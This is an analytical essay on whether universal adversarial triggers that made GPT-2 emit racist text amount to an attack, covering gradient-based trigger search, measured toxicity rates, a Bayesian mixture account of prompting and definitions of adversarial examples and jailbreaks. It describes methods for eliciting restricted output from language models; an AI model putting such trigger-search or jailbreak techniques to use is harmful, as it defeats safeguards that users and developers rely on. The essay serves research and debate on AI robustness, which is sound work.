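# Is eliciting toxic text from an unaligned base model an attack?

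## What did the GPT-2 trigger experiments do, and to what kind of model?

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. It can write at any length by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening with several coherent paragraphs. Later that year, Wallace, Feng and colleagues reported in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* that placing a short string of nonsense at the start of GPT-2's input made it produce racist text most of the time. They called the string a trigger and the procedure an attack.

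One can object to the word "attack", because OpenAI had trained GPT-2 only to predict web text and given it no rule against racist continuations. The strength of this objection depends on what such a model learns in training, and on what the researchers searched for, measured and compared.

### Tokens, prediction and loss

GPT-2 works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), the technical paper on GPT-2, describes a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens built with byte-pair encoding, a procedure that starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together. Common words become single tokens and rare words split into fragments. The model can therefore assign a probability to any string. There are about 10^28 possible strings of six tokens, nearly all of them gibberish,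 and a trigger can be any one of them.

The model treats a text as a chain of predictions. The probability of a text with tokens s₁ to sₙ is the product of the probabilities of each token given all the tokens before it:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the true next token:

loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

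If the model gave the true token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum, and if it gave a probability of 0.01, the token adds 4.6. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the average. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next word is whichever one the text contains (Vassar College lecture slides, 2025).

This loss is lowest when GPT-2's probabilities match the real frequencies of the text. If 3 of every 100 documents with a certain opening continue with an insult, the model does best by giving the insult a 3% probability after that opening, and does worse by giving it zero. The model's learned distribution is the full set of such probabilities, for every continuation of every context.

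Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. On one Wikipedia test set, the smallest GPT-2 had a perplexity of 37.5 and the largest 17.5, so the largest model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 17 words. Nonsense strings have very high perplexity.

### What GPT-2 learned from, and what later training adds

Radford and colleagues collected their training text, WebText, by following links from Reddit. They kept only pages whose link had earned at least 3 "karma", the site's score for users' approval. That gave 45 million links and, after cleaning, slightly more than 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. The karma threshold was a rough sign that other users had found a page interesting, educational or just funny, and it did not exclude abusive pages that users liked. Hugging Face, which hosts a copy of GPT-2, warns in its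 model description that the corpus contains a lot of unfiltered internet content.

GPT-2 learned skills from WebText that no one had set out to teach it. WebText contains some English sentences with their French translations, and a model that can translate predicts such passages better. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, concludes that a model trained this way may have learned tasks nobody yet knows about. Similarly, a model that can write invective predicts abusive passages better. OpenAI called GPT-2 "chameleon-like" because it adapts to the style and content of the text it is given.

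A base model is a model trained only to predict the next word. Teaching slides from the University of Washington (2026) describe its ability as "good autocomplete". When asked what two plus two is, a base model may give the answer, or it may produce three more quiz questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, stresses the limits of such a model and then presents post-training as the remedy.

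Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, in which developers continue training the model on example requests paired with good answers. They then typically train it on preferences. People or other models compare several answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers use the same methods to train refusals, including harmful requests among the examples and rewarding the model for declining them. A model that has gone through all this is a refusal-trained model, though papers often just say "aligned". *Deep Learning for Physicists* mentions that further training of GPT-2 could filter out offensive language, for instance in a version with parental controls.

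The GPT-2 that outside researchers received had gone through none of it. Because OpenAI worried about "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", it released the smallest model first and a larger one some months later, and temporarily held back the largest. This staged release did not change the model itself. In the notes released with the code, OpenAI wrote that the models' "robustness and worst case behaviors are not well-understood" and advised users to evaluate them carefully, especially if they used them without further training.

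The two relevant GPT-2 models are called 117M and 345M in the 2019 papers, after their parameter counts. OpenAI later corrected the counts to 124 million and 355 million, but this literature still uses the older names.

### How the search for a trigger works

Wallace and colleagues wanted a single string that would work on any input. Most earlier attacks on text models altered one input at a time, and a universal string has two advantages for an attacker. Anyone can copy it, and it may transfer, meaning that it may also work on models other than the one it was built for. Formally, they looked for the trigger t_adv that minimises

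E over t ∼ 𝒯 of [ ℒ(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ]

Here t is an input from some collection 𝒯, f is the model, ỹ is the output the attacker wants, and ℒ measures how far the model is from giving it. The semicolon means the trigger goes before the input.

Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't adjust them in small steps the way one can make every pixel of an image slightly brighter. The researchers adapted an earlier method called HotFlip, which uses the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside it. The search begins with a filler string such as "the the the". It runs the model on a batch of inputs and computes the gradient, which shows how to move a trigger token's embedding to lower the loss. It then estimates the effect of swapping in each token in the vocabulary by multiplying the difference between the two embeddings by that gradient. The estimate is crude, but scoring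 the entire vocabulary takes less computation than running the model once. The search then runs the model on the most promising candidates, keeps the best, moves on to the next position, and repeats until the trigger stops changing.

All this requires white-box access, that is, the model's internal parameters. Using a finished trigger requires only the ability to type.

In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues took a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative and searched for three words that would make it label positive reviews negative. They found "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding those words to the front of positive reviews cut the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A search for words that would make it label negative reviews positive produced "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers were more effective.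 A single word cut accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%.

Each review in this experiment has a right answer, because human raters had judged it and adding three irrelevant words does not change whether it is positive. Wallace and colleagues kept the added words from changing the answer by excluding words that carry sentiment from the search. A later rerun without this exclusion, *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026), shows why it was needed. The same algorithm produced "sucks lifeless lifeless", and accuracy on positive reviews dropped from 91% to 9%. This drop is bigger than the original one, but it is weaker evidence that the model made a mistake, because a review that opens with those words really is more negative than it was without them.

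One classification task in the 2019 paper is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Putting "nobody" before the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the true entailments as contradictions, though adding "nobody" does make a contradiction more likely. The question-answering result is harder to explain away. The researchers planted a string in a passage to make a model answer any question beginning with "why" with a fixed violent phrase that appeared nowhere in the dataset. It worked on 31.6% of such questions for the model they had optimised the string against, and on 49.7% for a different model not used in the search.

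### What the trigger did to GPT-2

GPT-2 offers no label to flip, so Wallace and colleagues had to decide what a successful attack would be. They could not hope to force one exact sentence, because a good language model continues whatever the user has written, and the continuation has to fit. They aimed at a kind of content instead. For a set 𝒴 of target texts, they minimised

E over y ∼ 𝒴, t ∼ 𝒯 of [ Σᵢ log(1 − p(yᵢ | t_adv, t, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)) ]

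Each term falls as the model gives more probability to the next token of a target text, so the search favours triggers after which the target texts become likely. At first the targets were racist tweets, and ordinary tweets stood in for what users might type. The researchers then found that a much simpler recipe did about as well: thirty racist sentences that they wrote themselves, averaging ten tokens, with no user input in the optimisation at all. (Heidenreich and Williams (2021), in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, count 32 sentences in that set.)

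The search on the 117M model started from six repeated a's and returned six nonsensical tokens, made up of fragments in capital letters, a run-together phrase about gods and dreams, and finally a plural noun for Black people. Wallace and colleagues then prompted the model with only this trigger, sampled 100 continuations, and labelled them by hand. They used top-k sampling with k = 10, a common setting that limits each next token to the ten the model rates most probable. They repeated this on the 345M model with the same trigger, which they had not optimised for that model. Their labels, in per cent, were as follows.

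| Label given by the researchers | 117M model | 345M model |
|---|---|---|
| Racist (racial and offensive) | 63 | 58 |
| Racial but not offensive | 20 | 18 |
| Offensive but not racial | 25 | 21 |
| Neither | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | 110 | 100 |

The column for the smaller model must contain an error, because its counts add up to 110 for 100 samples. The most likely explanation is a misprint in one of the middle rows, which would not affect the two figures people quote, 63% explicitly racist and 98% racial, offensive or both. The 98% is a loose measure because it includes passages that discuss race without being offensive, and a prompt that ends in the name of a racial group would be expected to produce text about race. The 63% is more useful, but the sorting still involved judgement, and Wallace and colleagues call the question highly subjective. One sample classed as racist, for example, is an invented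 news story about a politician's remarks on race.

To test whether the ethnic noun alone was responsible, Wallace and colleagues used it as the whole prompt. Of 100 samples, 2% contained explicit racism. This is the base rate, the frequency of the output with no attack, and it is too far below the trigger's 63% on the 117M model for chance to explain the difference. Chance could easily explain the smaller difference between that 63% and the 58% on the 345M model, since with 100 samples a measured 63% is compatible with a true rate of about 53% to 72%. The trigger therefore transferred with no detectable loss, and the larger model's racist text was also more fluent. Wallace and colleagues report that replacing the noun with the name of another ethnic or religious group still produces egregious text, but they give no count.

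Wallace and colleagues claim that the trigger works whatever the user types after it, and they print a few examples where it does. But all 200 labelled samples come from the trigger alone, so the rate of racist output when ordinary text follows the trigger is unknown. They trace the triggers' success on the classification and question-answering tasks to quirks of the datasets and shortcuts that the models had learned. They give no such analysis for GPT-2, whose triggers they describe simply as nonsensical.

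### Measurements by other groups

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues provided an independent check within months in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019). They were developing a way to steer a language model's output without retraining it, and they wanted toxic text to steer away from. They used the 345M model with the same top-k setting. Four volunteers labeled each passage as toxic or not, and toxicity is a broader category than explicit racism.

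When the prompt was a plain ethnic or religious noun, the volunteers marked 8%, 10% or 12% of passages as toxic, depending on the group named. Those percentages are 4, 5 and 6 passages out of 50, so the differences between groups aren't meaningful, and the combined figure of 15 out of 150 is a better summary. Dathathri and colleagues then tested the original trigger and nine new ones from the code that Wallace's team had released. Of the 500 passages, 318 (63.6%) were toxic. The rate for individual triggers ranged from 48% to 82%, with the original trigger the highest.

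This 63.6% is close to the earlier 63% only by coincidence. The 63.6% is an average over ten triggers on the larger model and counts toxicity of any kind, while the 63% comes from a single trigger on the smaller model and counts only explicit racism. A fairer comparison uses the original trigger on the 345M model, which both papers tested. Wallace and colleagues labelled 58% of those samples racist and another 21% offensive, and the total of 79% is close to the 82% that Dathathri's volunteers, working separately, called toxic.

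The comparison with plain nouns is less fair than it looks. All ten triggers contain a name or a dated term for an ethnic or religious group, and three also contain a swearword. Several are hostile before the model adds a word, whereas a bare noun is neutral. Some of the gap between 10% and 63.6% must come from that vocabulary and some from the particular arrangement the search found. Neither team separated the two effects, which would have required testing a third kind of prompt, an ordinary hostile sentence of about the same length.

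To reduce the toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise toxic comments and used it during generation to push GPT-2's internal activations away from toxicity. With the triggers still in place, the number of toxic passages fell from 318 of 500 (63.6%) to 23 (4.6%). The method didn't change GPT-2's parameters, so the same model could also produce non-toxic text after the same triggers.

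The search method does not require hateful target sentences. Heidenreich and Williams reused it on GPT-2 with new target sentences on four subjects: vaccine safety, climate change, the shape of the Earth and the "PizzaGate" conspiracy theory. For each subject they wrote one set of sentences in favour of a claim, one against and one mixed. They ran the search until they had 50 different triggers for each set, then drew 20 samples per trigger, for a total of 12,000 texts. Most samples on the broad subjects were on topic, with averages of 83% to 88% for vaccines and 73% to 86% for climate change. The averages were lower for the fringe subjects, at 6% to 19% for the flat Earth and 17% to 50% for PizzaGate, although the best trigger in each set still put at least half of its samples on topic.

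Opinion was much harder to control than subject. Triggers made from sentences that denied human-caused climate change still tended to produce text that affirmed it, and triggers made from sentences in favour of vaccines tended to produce text against them. On these two subjects, the trigger mostly determined what GPT-2 wrote about, but the model's learned distribution had more influence on which side it took.

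## Why say that there is nothing to break?

One can set out the objection to the word "attack" as a short argument about GPT-2:

1. OpenAI trained GPT-2 to match the probabilities of web text, and trained it for nothing else.
2. Web text contains toxic passages.
3. A prompt selects which part of that text the model continues.
4. So when a prompt selects toxic text and GPT-2 continues with more of it, the model is behaving as its training shaped it to behave, and nothing has failed.

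This argument is a reconstruction. Several authors hold one or more of its premises, but none seems to have argued the whole case in print. Denying that the triggers are attacks would take one more step after line 4, because it depends on what an attack has to break.

### Why the best predictor is sometimes toxic

The first premise has a mathematical form. Let P(x) be the true probability of a text x in the population that the corpus samples, and let Q(x) be the probability that the model gives it. The model's loss on x is −log Q(x), which equals −log P(x) + log(P(x)/Q(x)). Averaging over texts drawn from P gives

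expected loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

The first term, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can lower it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra loss from predicting with Q when the true distribution is P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P. Training can therefore lower the expected loss only by bringing the model's probabilities closer to those of the text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) gives the identity for whole sequences of words, and *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) shows that it also holds within each context for next-word prediction.

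In the earlier example, 3 of every 100 documents continue an opening with an insult. If we count only two outcomes, insult or no insult, a model that gives the insult a probability of 3% has an average loss of 0.135, which is the entropy of the outcomes and therefore the minimum. A model that gives the insult 10% has a loss of 0.171, and one that gives it 0.1% has a loss of 0.208. Underestimating the insult at 0.1% therefore adds twice as much loss above the minimum as overestimating it at 10%. A model that gave the insult no probability at all would have an infinite loss the first time one appeared. This objective doesn't favour politeness, so a developer who wants a polite model has to change the text, change the objective or train the model further.

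GPT-2 is not the best possible predictor, because the optimisation is imperfect, the data are finite and the model can express only some functions. We can check directly how far a model falls short, at least on average, by comparing its own uncertainty about the next word (the entropy of Q) with its loss on real text. If the model's probabilities match the text, the two must be equal. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) measured both for OLMo 2, an openly released family of language models, at several sizes. They agreed on the pretraining text for models that had had only pretraining. After further training on example answers, they agreed on the example answers but no longer on the pretraining text.

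This supports the first premise for base models and shows how quickly later training makes it false. But the check averages over all kinds of text, so a model could pass it while overestimating the probability of toxic continuations in some contexts and underestimating it in others. The loss also weights each context by how often it occurs. A string that never occurs in web text contributes nothing to the loss, so the loss does not determine what the best predictor should do after a nonsense trigger.

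### How much toxic text GPT-2 learned from

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested the second premise on GPT-2's training corpus. They scored documents with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability that readers would find a comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make them leave a discussion. They counted documents that scored 0.5 or more as toxic, and these made up 4.3% of the corpus, or roughly 340,000 of its 8 million documents. The figure was 2.1% in an open replica of the corpus, which other researchers built from a different but overlapping period of Reddit links.

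The higher rate is surprising because OpenAI had made some effort to keep such text out, excluding links from a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive Reddit forums. "Web text" in the first premise therefore means web text after a light filter, and someone could reply that the filter shows that OpenAI wanted a cleaner model. But the filter had little effect. Gehman and colleagues traced at least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents to r/The_Donald, which Reddit later put behind a warning, and at least 4,000 to r/WhiteRights, which Reddit banned. Both counts are minimums because the corpus had no record of where each link had appeared.

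The percentages come from a classifier that makes mistakes. When three of the researchers judged 100 web documents, they agreed with it on 88%. Such classifiers also tend to flag harmless text that mentions a minority group or uses African American English. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of harmless documents, that alone would account for nearly half of the 4.3%. The premise still holds, because it requires only that the corpus contain toxic text, but any calculation that uses the 4.3% figure is less reliable.

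### How a prompt shifts the odds

The third premise, that a prompt selects what the model continues, also has a mathematical version. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊. One can think of the components as the text distributions of different sources, say abusive forums and everything else. If the ill-behaved component has weight α, the probability of any text s is

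P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)

Now let s be a prompt. By Bayes' rule, the probability that s came from the ill-behaved component is

w(s) = α P₋(s) / P(s)

and the probability that it came from the other component is (1 − α) P₊(s) / P(s). Dividing the first by the second removes P(s) and leaves the odds:

w(s) / (1 − w(s)) = [α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

The odds that a document is toxic, given the prompt, are the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the prompt is in toxic text than in ordinary text. The model then continues from P₋ with probability w(s) and from P₊ otherwise. Suppose α is 4.3%, so the prior odds are 0.045. A prompt twenty times as common in toxic documents as in harmless ones raises the odds to 0.90, a probability of 47%. The prompt changes only the evidence about what kind of document this is, not the model's parameters.

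How far a string moves the odds between the two components depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under them, so a string that is extremely rare in both can still move the odds a long way. The argument can therefore cover nonsense strings, but experiments would have to test whether the 2019 triggers work this way.

Wolf and colleagues use the mixture to prove a theorem about how long a prompt has to be. Suppose that the two components stay distinguishable, in the sense that each further sentence drawn from P₋ adds at least β to the expected logarithm of the ratio. Then there is a prompt of

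(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences that brings the model's behaviour to within ε of the ill-behaved component's. The length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Making toxic text a thousand times rarer adds 6.9/β sentences to the guaranteed length. The researchers estimated β at about 20 for the chat version of Llama 2, a model from Meta that has had safety training, and at about a fifth of that for the base version. So a thousandfold reduction in α would add about a third of a sentence for the chat model and fewer than two sentences for the base model.

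Anyone can split any distribution into two parts and call one of them bad, so the mixture formula is true of every language model and is not evidence by itself. It becomes a real hypothesis once we add that the parts are distinct and stay distinct as the prompt grows. Wolf and colleagues couldn't test this hypothesis directly, because there is no known way to extract the components from a trained model. Instead, they made a stand-in for P₋ by fine-tuning the chat model on statements that show an unwanted behaviour, such as disagreeableness or hostility to immigration. They then fed text from the stand-in to the original chat model, whose output came to resemble the stand-in's after about three sentences. The same method worked on the base model. These results fit the theory, but we would expect much the same results if models simply imitated the tone of their prompts.

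### The 2019 figures in bits

The odds formula gives a rough measure of the original trigger's effect. Wallace and colleagues labelled 2% of GPT-2's continuations explicitly racist when the prompt was a bare ethnic noun, and 63% when it was the six-token trigger. The odds therefore rose from 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204 to 0.63/0.37 = 1.70, a factor of about 83. Since one bit of evidence doubles the odds, and 83 is about 2 to the power 6.4, the trigger supplied about 6.4 bits.

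Spread over six tokens, that is a little over one bit each. If the evidence from the tokens multiplied, each would have to be only about 2.1 times as likely in racist text as in other text. So on the mixture view, six modest pieces of evidence pointing the same way are enough to raise the probability from 2% to 63%, even though the rise looks like a change in the model's character.

The 6.4-bit figure is an illustration rather than a measurement. The control prompt was already on topic, so 2% is not the rate with no prompt. If that rate were one in a thousand, the full shift would be 10.7 bits. The noun in the control is also the trigger's last token, so the 6.4 bits are strictly the effect of the other five tokens. With only 100 samples per prompt, the true rates could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7% for the noun and from 53% to 72% for the trigger. Pairing the extremes gives a factor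 between 15 and about 1,000, or 4 to 10 bits.

Treating the share of racist texts as the weight of the ill-behaved component also assumes that this component always yields an explicitly racist statement and that the other never does. If the ill-behaved component did so only 80% of the time, the same data would give 7.2 bits. Wallace and colleagues also sampled only from the ten likeliest tokens at each step, so their percentages describe a trimmed version of the learned distribution. Most importantly, any two percentages convert into some number of bits, so the conversion shows that the result is compatible with a mixture but can't show that GPT-2 behaves like one.

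### What GPT-2 writes after natural prompts

Better evidence comes from prompts that people wrote. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from the open replica of GPT-2's corpus and cut each in half. They used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt and kept the second as the human continuation. For each prompt, they drew 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens from the smallest GPT-2 and scored them with the same classifier. They also tried GPT-2 with no prompt.

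To test one way of making GPT-2 less toxic, the researchers also trained a copy of it further on non-toxic web documents and, for comparison, another copy on toxic ones. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of 25 samples scored as toxic.

| Prompt | GPT-2 as released | After more training on non-toxic text | After more training on toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 9 | 93 |
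| Non-toxic half-sentence | 48 | 23 | 77 |
| Toxic half-sentence | 88 | 59 | 96 |

In each of the first two columns, more toxic prompts produce more toxic output, as the third premise predicts. Across each row, the toxicity of the output follows that of the training text, which is the strongest support here for the idea that GPT-2 writes abuse because it learned from abuse. In the last column, the copy trained on toxic text was *less* likely to produce toxic output after a harmless half-sentence (77%) than after no prompt (93%). This fits the mixture especially well, because a harmless prompt is evidence for the benign component and should lower the odds of toxic output.

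These numbers look alarming because they give the chance of at least one toxic sample in 25. If each sample with no prompt has the same chance of being toxic, 33% for 25 samples means about 1.6% per sample. With prompts, the chance varies from prompt to prompt, so the same conversion gives only a minimum for the average: 2.6% per sample after non-toxic prompts and 8% after toxic ones. The true averages could be much higher. The experiment therefore does not quite supply the control that the 2019 work lacked, an ordinary hostile prompt to compare with the trigger. The trigger's 63% was a per-sample rate, based on human judgement, and covered only explicit racism.

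The "non-toxic" prompts are not ordinary text either. Gehman and colleagues drew equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so about 50,000 of the 100,000 full sentences were toxic, but only 22,000 of the prompts were. At least 28,000 of the 77,000 non-toxic prompts must therefore be the beginnings of toxic sentences. Some of these beginnings look harmless to a reader but still help a model predict toxic text. Of the 1,225 prompts that led every unmodified model tested to produce extremely toxic text at least once, most were toxic themselves, and the innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of". On the argument's terms, GPT-2 was correct to assign abuse a higher probability than usual after such prompts.

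GPT-3 did no better than the small GPT-2, despite having more than a thousand times as many parameters. It produced at least one toxic text for 87% of toxic prompts and 50% of non-toxic ones. If toxic text were a prediction error, we would expect a much better predictor to produce less of it. The models' similar training text seems to have mattered more than their size.

The argument covers only as much toxicity as people would have written in the same place. Any excess is an ordinary prediction error. The dataset's human continuations cannot show whether GPT-2 is as toxic as the web or worse. Their average toxicity was 0.38, higher than the 0.29 of the prompts, and a continuation's toxicity was almost unrelated to its prompt's (a correlation of −0.08). Both results are due in large part to the sampling, because in a dataset rich in toxic sentences, a mild prompt often means that the abuse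 is in the continuation. The human average also isn't directly comparable with GPT-2's 0.75 after toxic prompts, because it is taken over single continuations, while GPT-2's figure is the average of the *highest* score among 25 samples.

In *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large language model of that name, Google researchers compared their model's continuations with human ones on the same prompts. They too attributed the high human toxicity after mild prompts to the sampling. The toxicity of their model's continuations rose closely with that of the prompts, which they linked to the common observation that large models sometimes follow their prompts too strongly. If that holds for GPT-2, then premise 3 is true but line 4 needs a qualification, because some of the toxic output would go beyond what web text warrants. A fair test would take random sentences from the web, without favouring toxic ones,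 and compare one human continuation with one from the model, but neither group ran such a test.

### Who holds which part

Even researchers who attack language models largely accept the premises about data. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) note that developers train on web text with a substantial amount of objectionable content. They describe later safety training as an after-the-fact "repair" of models that can already produce such content. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) note that GPT-2, which they use in their experiments, had not been trained as a chatbot or aligned. They attribute the toxicity of base models to "faithfully modeling the distribution of Internet text", but add in the same sentence that base models can exacerbate the biases and toxicity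 of their data. These two claims are in tension, since a faithful model would reproduce its data's toxicity without adding to it.

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, gives the fullest statement of the third premise. Janus calls any model trained purely to predict a simulator, and calls the people and voices that appear in its output simulacra. The prompt determines which simulacra appear. Janus compares this to physics, where one set of laws governs every object and the starting conditions determine what happens. On this view, the racist speaker in a GPT-2 sample is a character produced by the prompt. The same model would continue an anti-racist speech just as readily, and neither speaker's opinions belong to the model.

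Janus holds this only to the extent that training has produced the predictor that the objective describes. Another point in the essay complicates premise 3. Most prompts that produce coherent text never occur in the training data, so the model must be extending patterns rather than retrieving passages. The phrase "selects which part of that text" is therefore imprecise. There is no record of how people continued a new prompt, so calling the model's continuation correct means trusting its extrapolation.

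In the essay, Janus also accepts that the argument excuses popular falsehoods. A base model's objective is to be realistic, which sometimes means repeating what people get wrong. If a toxic continuation is no failure because the web would contain it, then a popular falsehood is no failure either. Someone who thinks a base model makes a mistake when it answers a factual question falsely therefore has a reason to doubt the step to line 4, although the mistake might instead lie in using a text predictor as an encyclopedia.

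The philosopher Millière (2023) comes closest to making the whole case in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, which covers premises 1 to 3 and most of line 4. He argues that base models produce hate speech because their outputs reflect the statistics of text by all sorts of people and communities online. He also argues that they have no particular disposition to refuse risky requests, though later experiments on base models put this in doubt. He attributes both traits to the pretraining objective, which promotes only plausible text. For example, given a title announcing instructions for making a biological weapon at home, a base model will probably continue with the instructions.

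Even so, Millière lists the 2019 triggers among adversarial attacks, as do Carlini and colleagues. Millière describes such attacks as inputs that fool a model into "erroneous or otherwise unexpected and problematic behaviour", so a trigger can count as one even if GPT-2 made no error. Wolf and colleagues note that pretrained models "are not aligned to begin with", but they still cite the trigger experiments as an example of how brittle *alignment* methods are. GPT-2 had been through none of those methods. Gehman and colleagues, who supply most of the evidence that GPT-2's abuse comes from its data, call the phenomenon "toxic degeneration" and recommend better selection of training text. They blame the people who chose the corpus, which is compatible with the model having learned it well.

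## What has to go wrong for an input to count as an attack?

The argument that GPT-2 had nothing to break concludes that the model did not fail. Whether the trigger was an attack then depends on what an attack has to make go wrong. Writers on machine-learning security have given at least three answers, often without separating them:

- The model errs. Its output is wrong by some standard, either a correct answer that people can supply or the objective it learned from.
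- The model does something that its developer trained it to avoid.
- The input breaches someone's security requirement, meaning a condition that a user, the operator of a product or a third party needs the system to meet, such as "outsiders do not control what it writes".

The argument about GPT-2 covers only errors and trained restrictions, not users, operators or third parties. OpenAI trained the model only to predict web text, so there was no trained restriction to breach, and abusive text could be a good prediction. Even if the model did not fail, it follows that there was no attack only if an attack must make the model itself fail.

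### Errors

Research on adversarial examples started with errors. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a wrong label. For an image x with m pixel values, a classifier f and a target label l, they looked for the change r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

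Here ‖r‖₂ measures the size of the change, and the last condition keeps every pixel within its allowed range. They found such changes for every network they studied, and a person could hardly tell the altered images from the originals. AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, labeled every image in one altered set "ostrich".

The label counts as wrong because Szegedy and colleagues explicitly assume that a tiny change to a picture does not change what it shows, so the correct answer for x is also correct for x + r. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justified this assumption by the limited precision of digital images. These often store only 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently when they differ by less than that at every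 pixel. Larger changes can also leave the correct answer unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues shifted every pixel in pictures of handwritten digits by a quarter of its range, in whichever direction raised the classifier's loss. People could still read the digits, but a simple classifier got 99.9% of them wrong.

Nobody had trained these classifiers to resist such changes. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that standard training does not select for functions that resist them, and Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling near an image rarely finds. The training loss is an average over ordinary images, so a classifier could have nearly the best possible loss and still fail on nearly every adversarial image. If an attack had to make a model fail at its training objective, the original adversarial images would barely qualify. They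 qualify because a person can see what the picture shows. The trigger that flipped the classification of film reviews from positive to negative meets the same standard.

No such standard applies to the GPT-2 trigger. Nobody can say what text correctly follows six fragments that no author ever wrote in that order, and the training loss does not settle the question either. This supports the argument about GPT-2, but in a weaker form than the claim in line 4 that the model behaved as its training shaped it to. For a nonsense trigger on its own, we can establish only that we have no standard by which the output was an error.

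The case is different when ordinary text follows the trigger. Suppose a user types a neutral sentence about her mother, and a string that someone else put in front of it makes GPT-2 continue with racist abuse. If GPT-2 is part of a product meant to help the user with her sentence, the string should have made no difference, and a reader could call the continuation wrong for the same reason as the flipped review. A base model that only predicts text has no such purpose. It treats its whole input as one document, and an odd opening is evidence about what kind of document it is.

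Later definitions still require a mistake, but the input no longer has to be a slightly changed version of an ordinary one. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a definition from Goodfellow and others, on which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024), which covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, uses similar wording. The attacks that developers must guard against, where appropriate, include inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake, which the article calls "adversarial examples" or "model evasion".

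Wallace and colleagues open their paper with the same idea, describing adversarial attacks as changes to inputs that cause models to make errors. They say what the error was for film reviews, sentence pairs and reading comprehension, but not for GPT-2.

Other writers have stretched the definition to cover such cases. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an adversarial example as a modified sample that induces "misclassification or misbehavior". In their 2023 paper on aligned models, Carlini and colleagues first describe adversarial examples as inputs that cause "incorrect behavior", then switch to harmful behaviour because developers intend these models for many different tasks. "Misbehaviour" covers the GPT-2 trigger only if we have an account of how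 GPT-2 ought to behave. For a refusal-trained model, the developer's safety training provides such an account.

### Behaviour that the developer trained the model to avoid

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, define a restricted behaviour as one that developers have trained a model to avoid. In a jailbreak, the attacker takes a prompt P that asks for such a behaviour, submits a modified version P′, and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to P. Wei and colleagues write that these attacks aim to "elicit unsafe capabilities rather than cause model errors", and they do not grade the answers for accuracy. A model that gives correct instructions for making a poison has done what its developer tried to prevent, but it has not made an error like AlexNet's when it labelled altered images as ostriches.

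Under this definition, researchers have to show that the restriction exists. To do this, Wei and colleagues took 32 prompts from tests in which OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the developers had marked these requests as unsafe. They also had GPT-4 generate harmful requests and kept 317 that both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused. The model's refusal of P is the control, because it shows that the model would not have answered without the modification.

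In the GPT-2 experiment, P would be a plain request for racist text that the model declines, but OpenAI had not trained GPT-2 to decline anything. The closest prompt Wallace and colleagues tested was the bare ethnic noun, after which 2% of samples were racist. But that low rate may simply mean that most web text on the subject is not racist.

Carlini and colleagues formalized the idea of a restriction as a test. Their test uses a function isToxic, which in their experiments checks the output for chosen toxic words, and a model Gen that is "never supposed to generate" text the function flags. An input X causes harm if isToxic(Gen(X)) is true. They attacked three models, including the unaligned GPT-2. The most effective attack they compared could change up to 30 tokens and succeeded against GPT-2 in 84% of attempts.

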